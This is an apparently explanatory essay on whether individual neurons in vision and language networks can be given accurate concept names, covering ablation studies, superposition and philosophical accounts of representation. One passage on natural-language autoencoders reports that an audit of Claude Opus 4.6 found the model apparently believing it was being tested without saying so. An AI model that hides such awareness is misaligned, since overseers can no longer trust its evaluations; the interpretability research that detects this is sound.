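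In an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to units that extend from one pattern to a neighbouring one. For example, a unit for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

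A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activation, so a unit that represents one concept when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. In the example with three concepts, unit 2 has "grass" at its positive pole and "face" at its negative one, so it stands for two unrelated concepts even though each pole has a good name. The percentages are preliminary estimates, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. They can't be compared with the 1.7% for GPT-2 XL, which came from a different model and a different kind of score.

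A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most units had either a single role or a clear main one. Given a written description of a unit, a language model could tell passages where the unit fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

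The test behind the last result is easier to pass than it sounds. A description that is too broad can do well against random text, because few random passages come near the unit's subject. The good descriptions also apply mainly to strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The researchers had some reason to focus on these, since the model depended on them most.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of units rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. A person who wants to follow the computation for one token therefore has more units to read in a larger model, even if each is easy to name.

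### Inputs, outputs and groups

Whether a unit stands for one concept may depend on whether the researcher looks at its inputs or its output. An MLP unit adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the information that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the unit's output has one meaning. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper. An automatic description based on the unit's inputs doesn't mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, units added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

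One concept can also belong to several units. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of units that repeatedly matter for the same predictions. One group in Llama 3.1 8B has six units, each in a different layer, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". The researchers switched off the other MLP units in those layers, except for four that matter for many kinds of text, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

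| Units of the group that stay on | Average change in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest unit and its best partner | 0.07 |
| The strongest unit alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest unit produces much of the group's effect by itself, but the others can replace it. The label "the unit for words after 'an'" roughly describes its role but wrongly implies that no other unit shares it. Other groups have less redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

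Small groups account for only part of the model's behaviour. For 10.3% of new texts, a group of at most 128 units could explain at least one layer's contribution to the next-word prediction, compared with 3% for random groups. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method may have missed other groups, partly because it uses only the last token of each text.

Units share one weakness with features in practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected units detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The units steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. It is also unclear how much of this work applies to the most capable commercial models, because companies do not publish their designs, as testingthewaters (2026) notes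 in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

### Networks with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its units are easier to name. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model did not need for a particular task, and the part that remained was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

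One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two MLP units did most of the early computation. The first was active for both single and double quotation marks, and the second was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Even here, one unit distinguishes two concepts by its sign, though the two concepts are related and the connections make the arrangement easy to follow.

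Sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable. The researchers also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while current language models have billions. They report only preliminary work on using sparse models to explain existing ones.

For a language model that already exists, units now seem a better place to start than features. Units need no extra training and are part of the network's actual computation, whereas features only approximate that computation and vary between training runs. Features could still be necessary for concepts that, like the face in the example, have no unit of their own. Researchers still dispute how common such concepts are, and the evidence from subject–verb agreement and a few recent models is too limited to settle the question.

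Researchers can also describe the whole pattern without dividing it into units or features, which is closer to Smolensky's view of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn a list of activations into a written description, and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions pointed to cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not mention it. The descriptions are much more detailed than a one-word label, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require them to be true.

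## Does the network use a unit as its name says?

Researchers choose a unit's name by scoring how well it matches the inputs that activate the unit. The score doesn't depend on what the network then does with the activation. If the next layer multiplied the activation of the unit in the ten-picture example by zero, the unit would have no effect on the output, but "vehicle" would still have an IoU of 1 at a threshold of 0.5.

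This is why Freiesleben sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active on the concept's instances (coactivation), and removing or changing it must change the concept's functional role, which is what the concept does in the network's predictions. In his example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. He accepts that most real cases will meet the conditions only approximately.

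Researchers usually test the second condition by ablation. They set a unit's activation to zero or another constant, then compare the network's outputs before and after, without retraining it.

### The case against single units

Freiesleben argues that the evidence for single units fails both conditions. On coactivation, he notes that even the best units in Network Dissection have an IoU of only about 0.3, that the cut-off of 0.04 has no stated justification, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Many units also share a concept, with up to 37 units in one ResNet matching "airplane".

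A low IoU is weaker evidence than he suggests, because even a useful unit, such as the airplane detector in VGG-16, can have one.

He relies on *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), for evidence of the units' functional role. He reads their results as showing that removing one unit lowers a class's accuracy by about 8% on average, and by 50% in an extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the network only slightly worse at recognising airplanes.

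This inference does not hold if the units can replace each other. If any one of the 37 were enough to recognise an airplane, removing one would change nothing, but removing all of them would destroy the ability. The six units for words after "an" in Llama 3.1 8B could replace each other in a similar way.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

The experiments began with a surprising result about units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity as

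(highest class average − average for all other classes) / (highest class average + average for all other classes),

where the averages are of the unit's activations. A unit that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became on test images.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network for larger photographs, selective units were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that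 studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm a network.

A unit can fit its name well and still have low class selectivity. Suppose a network has ten classes, five of which are wheeled vehicles, and a unit has an activation of 0.9 for those five and 0 for the rest. It detects wheels perfectly, but its selectivity is only (0.9 − 0.4)/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.38. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features such as wheels. They repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can be high for a unit that carries information about several classes, but it predicted importance no better than selectivity did.

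The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because a usually inactive unit is often at zero but may rarely take its average value.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalized class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

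The experiments with the penalty, which Freiesleben cites in support of his view, show that a network can do without selective units if training discourages them. They don't rule out that an ordinary network that has learned a wheel unit relies on it.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablations and measured accuracy separately for each class. One unit in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. An overall average can easily hide such losses because, with 365 equally common classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

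Other units showed the same pattern. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs, but did not halve the network's overall accuracy. For more than half of the units in this layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Some of these drops could be luck, because the researchers picked the worst of 365 classes for each unit. Suppose removing a unit changes the result for 20 of a class's 200 test images, with improvements and losses equally likely. The class's accuracy would typically move by about 2 percentage points, and the largest drop among 365 such classes would be about 6 or 7 points. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because the largest class drops were smaller when the researchers removed random directions instead of units.

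The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Removing units with a higher IoU with a concept also tended to lower accuracy on one class more, though this relationship was weaker.

Their most direct test of names used five copies of the network with different starting weights. A simple classifier used each unit's IoU with every concept in Network Dissection to predict which scene class the network would recognize less accurately, by the largest margin, if the unit were removed. After training on three copies, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units in the other two. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time, although a fairer baseline would be higher if some classes are often the worst affected. Knowing what a unit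 responds to therefore helps predict what the network uses it for, although the classifier was wrong for most units.

### Removing several units at once

Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of a class. They used training images for the ranking, then removed the top units and measured the effect on other images. The table shows the results for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

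| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four units most important to the class responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing when recognizing that class. Removing the 20 most important units eliminated nearly all of it, while accuracy across all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Results were similar for the other classes. When the researchers removed the 20 units most important to each class, accuracy at recognizing that class fell to 53.0% on average.

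This is strong evidence that small groups of units matter for particular classes, but weaker evidence that the network uses those units as named, because Bau and colleagues chose the units for their importance and looked at their names afterwards. The units most important for ski resorts could have suitable names even if many other units named "snow" did nothing. A direct test would remove all the units named "snow" and check whether snow still influences the network's answer.

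A second experiment did start from the units' names, using an image generator trained to produce outdoor pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues ranked the units of one layer by their IoU with trees in the generated pictures and removed the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Other objects remained, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

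Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. The units therefore influence whether a door appears, and the rest of the network affects where it can appear and what it looks like.

Freiesleben calls the group's earlier work on image generators "a strong step in the right direction". The tree experiment comes close to meeting his conditions for a group of units. It does not meet his challenge to show individual units whose removal destroys a concept's role, because eliminating about half of the trees required removing 20 units.

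### Testing GPT-4's explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested both conditions on the names that GPT-4 had written for units in the language model GPT-2 XL. The study sampled 300 units from the roughly 1,700 whose names had scored at least 0.8, which made up the top 0.6% of all units.

The coactivation test used GPT-3.5 to produce 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. It also used GPT-3.5 to judge whether text that activated the unit fitted the explanation. A unit counted as active if its activation was above zero.

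- Of the phrases that fitted the explanation, 64% activated the unit.
- Of the phrases that activated the unit, 50% fitted the explanation.

Like Oikarinen and colleagues, the paper treats the name as a prediction of the unit's activity, so it calls the first figure precision and the second recall. One unit with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten texts per unit, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that the five include one is about 0.5%.

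The threshold of zero is strict in one respect, since it counts even the faintest response to an unrelated word as an error. A higher threshold would probably remove some of these errors, but the units would also miss more of the phrases that fit their explanations.

To test whether a network uses a unit as its name says, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between inputs. The researchers first give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the activation of a unit for years. They then give it "The year after 2023 is" and replace the unit's activation with the recorded one. If the unit carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

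The tests used numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers swapped a growing share of a layer's units, starting with those whose explanations fitted the concept best. On most tasks, swapping these units changed the answers no more than swapping randomly chosen ones. Units for numbers had somewhat more effect than random ones. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single unit changed the model's behaviour.

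The swap can fail even when a unit's name is accurate. A unit that is equally active for every year would be correctly named "years", and the model might need it to recognise that the question is about a year. But its activation would be the same for 2000 and 2023, so swapping it could not change the answer. A failed swap shows that the unit does not determine which year the model uses, but ablating the unit could still reveal another role.

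Another comparison suggests the names were a large part of the problem. The researchers also chose units whose activations were high for the concept and low for other words in the test sentences. These units had far stronger effects than those GPT-4 had picked out. In the first layer, the best 20% accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So when the researchers measured coactivation on the task's own inputs, it did help to find units that the model used. But these effects required hundreds of units, which supports Freiesleben's doubts about single ones.

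### Hallucination neurons

A name for a unit's effect can be wrong even if the unit predicts the behaviour well. An earlier study reported that a very small set of "hallucination neurons" both detects made-up answers and helps cause them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tested this claim on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model.

The researchers had each model answer every question ten times. They kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using as few units as possible. On general trivia questions, nine of Gemma's 348,160 units were enough for fairly good predictions. The researchers then set the selected units to zero or doubled their activations while the model answered 500 other questions. They repeated this with five random seeds.

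| Model and questions | Units at zero | Unchanged | Units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 47.2% correct | 49.6% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 47.7% correct | 48.6% | 46.7% |

Switching these units off produced slightly fewer correct answers. The differences are statistically significant, and the researchers take them as confirmation that the units have a causal effect. But if the units caused the models to make things up, as the name "hallucination neuron" implies, switching them off should have produced more correct answers. The units might just as well help the models to answer, or support some general ability that the researchers did not test.

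The comparison with random units is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives a single figure for them in each model, 0.482 and 0.504, and doesn't make clear what it measures. If these figures are accuracies, removing random units changed accuracy by 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points, about as much as removing the selected units did.

Of the 22 units selected on Gemma's three collections of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit outside the selection. Other units may therefore carry much the same information, which would remain after the selected units were removed. Nobody removed the units one at a time, so the experiment provides no evidence about the role of any single unit.

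### Units for emotions

Interventions gave clearer results for emotions. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that accept text, images and sound. The models had to recognise anger, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral expression in photographs of faces and recordings of speech.

For each emotion, the researchers counted how often every MLP unit had a positive activation. They assigned each unit to the emotion for which it was active most often, and scored it by how much more often it was active for that emotion than for the second. They selected the top 0.5% of units for each emotion, then switched them off or raised their activations by half on new examples. The table gives the changes in accuracy on faces, in percentage points.

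| Model | Matching emotion, units off | Other emotions, units off | Matching emotion, units raised | Other emotions, units raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | −25.8 | +2.5 | +16.5 | −4.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −10.3 | +0.8 | +4.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | −10.4 | +0.3 | +3.0 | −0.9 |

Switching off the same number of random units changed accuracy by about one point at most. Switching off units that the researchers had found with recordings of speech even lowered Gemma's accuracy on faces with the matching emotion, by 18.1 points.

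These groups meet both of Freiesleben's conditions much better than the hallucination neurons do, but it is less certain what their names refer to. A unit named "anger" could respond to signs of anger in a face or simply make the model more likely to answer "anger". Raising the activation of the second kind of unit would improve accuracy on angry faces and reduce it on all other faces.

In Gemma, the losses on the four other emotions add up to 18.2 points, slightly more than the 16.5-point gain on the matching one, so average accuracy over the five emotions did not improve. But switching the units off lowered this average by about 3 points, so the units seem to do more than shift answers from one emotion to another.

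Zhao and colleagues recognise that many of the units are in late layers, where the model may already be choosing its answer. They shuffled the answer options and made the models reply with a letter, so the units cannot just promote a fixed word or letter. The units could still promote the choice of anger, whatever its letter, which would also explain why units found with speech affect answers about faces. Counting how often the models call faces that aren't angry "angry" after the intervention would help to separate the two readings.

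### When is a unit wrong?

Saying that a unit for anger responds wrongly to a calm face assumes that the unit stands for anger. If it stands for whatever activates it, it can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A mental symbol for horses might also respond to a cow on a dark night. That response is a mistake if the symbol means "horse", but not if it means "horse or cow on a dark night". The symbol's causes are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which meaning it has.

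*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) calls the general difficulty the "problem of error". A theory that explains representation by its causes has to distinguish the causes of correct representations from the causes of incorrect ones.

For hidden units, the answer depends on the membership threshold. The next table lists the errors of the unit from the ten pictures under different names and thresholds. A false alarm is a picture that activates the unit but doesn't fit the name, and a miss is a picture that fits the name but doesn't activate the unit.

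| Name | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | false alarms: train, table, clock | false alarm: train | none |
| Vehicle | false alarms: table, clock | none | miss: train |
| Man-made thing | none | misses: table, clock | misses: train, table, clock |
| Whatever activates the unit | none | none | none |

The unit's activations are the same whichever name and threshold the observer chooses, but those choices determine whether the unit counts as wrong about the train. An observer who chooses them to maximise the IoU will tend to pick the combination with the fewest errors.

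The last row corresponds to the symbols of Giordano and Theseider Dupré. An input belongs to C₂₇ because it activates unit 27, so the unit cannot be wrong about C₂₇. Adding terms to a logical formula can gradually bring it closer to the same result. If a unit named "visible wheel" activates for a train without one, adding "OR train" to the name turns that false alarm into an instance, just as adding "cow on a dark night" does for the horse symbol.

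The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state means what it indicated while the system was learning, so other causes can trigger it in error later. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would have triggered the symbol during learning too, if one had come along. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) considers Dretske's project the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information, but also finds a difficulty with its appeal to the learning period.

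A neural network's learning period is unusually well defined because its training examples are recorded, but those examples may still not settle what a unit means. If cloudy lungs and one hospital's markings always occurred together in training, the unit indicated both. Its training then gives no reason to call a later response to the markings alone a mistake.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

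Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can represent the property wrongly.

Carrying information is too weak a test on its own. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does not use them to represent its age. The first two criteria resemble Freiesleben's conditions, except that a unit can carry information about a concept without being active when the concept is present. For example, a unit that is always inactive for beds and active for everything else carries perfect information about beds. The third criterion rules out names that cover whatever activates the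 unit, because under such a name the unit could never be wrong.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three ideas to a network that decides whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching items or neither does. If the items are faces, one part of the network might carry the information that the two faces in the second pair have the same expression, and the network uses this information to reach its answer. If that part carries this information when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that the part misrepresented the faces.

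Bau and colleagues made tiny changes, invisible to a person, to a photograph of a ski resort until VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees fell. The units for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed none. Calling the "bed" unit's activation a mistake helps to explain the network's wrong answer. If the unit were named "bed or a suitably altered ski slope" instead, its activation would not be a mistake, but the name would explain less.

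How a network uses a unit can also help to choose a threshold. If the network outputs "transport" exactly when the unit's activation exceeds 0.5, then 0.5 is a boundary in the network's own computation, not just one the observer chose. But in most networks, many later units receive the same activation. One might respond when it exceeds 0.5 and another only when it exceeds 0.8. For the unit from the ten pictures, "vehicle" would suit the first use and "visible wheel" the second, so knowing how the network uses a unit may not settle on a single name for it.

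*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but objects that her account makes representation relative to a task. It also rejects her third condition, which Harding includes because misrepresentation should explain failure, as representation explains success. The paper replies that neither explains anything alone, so the possibility of error is not needed to identify a representation.

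Dropping the third criterion would bring back the question of what counts as an error when naming units, but keeping it does not fully answer that question. Beds, pillows and night tables usually appear together, so one unit can carry information about all three, the network can use this information to recognise bedrooms, and the unit could misrepresent any of them. As stated, the criteria also set no minimum for information or use, so they do not settle whether a unit represents beds if it matters for recognising youth hostels and hardly at all for anything else.

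### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, avoids saying that networks have concepts. He argues that a concept connects to other concepts and that people can enrich it by adding connections. For example, someone with the concept of a dog can use what they know about legs, fur and ears when a new kind of problem requires it. Boge doubts that current training, which minimises one fixed measure of error, gives networks this flexibility, so a network may lack a concept even when people can use that concept to describe one of its units.

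Boge suggests that networks instead develop functional concept proxies. Something is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles as the concept in all of those tasks but fails to do so in at least one other task. An automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person" because its designers built one in. Boge thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies themselves, and he cites Network Dissection as evidence.

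On this account, a unit for lung opacity could be a proxy for that concept on one hospital's X-rays but fail on another's. Its name would be correct for the first hospital's tasks. Boge recommends finding a proxy's limits by changing the task or using altered images like the one of the ski resort. He would not need to decide whether the unit "really" means lung opacity or a hospital's markings.

The difficulty is then in choosing the tasks. An observer who includes only the first hospital's images finds a proxy without errors, much as one who sets the threshold at 0.8 finds a perfect wheel detector. The definition is also strict within the chosen set, since the proxy must play all the same roles as the concept in every task. A unit that merely helps to recognise ski resorts would not qualify as a proxy for snow.

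Under Boge's definition, a proxy can be a single unit or a pattern over a whole layer. He also warns that a network may succeed by using features for which no researcher has a concept yet. A search through a vocabulary would still return a name for the unit involved, and the unit would then seem to make mistakes whenever it correctly responded to the feature instead of the named concept.
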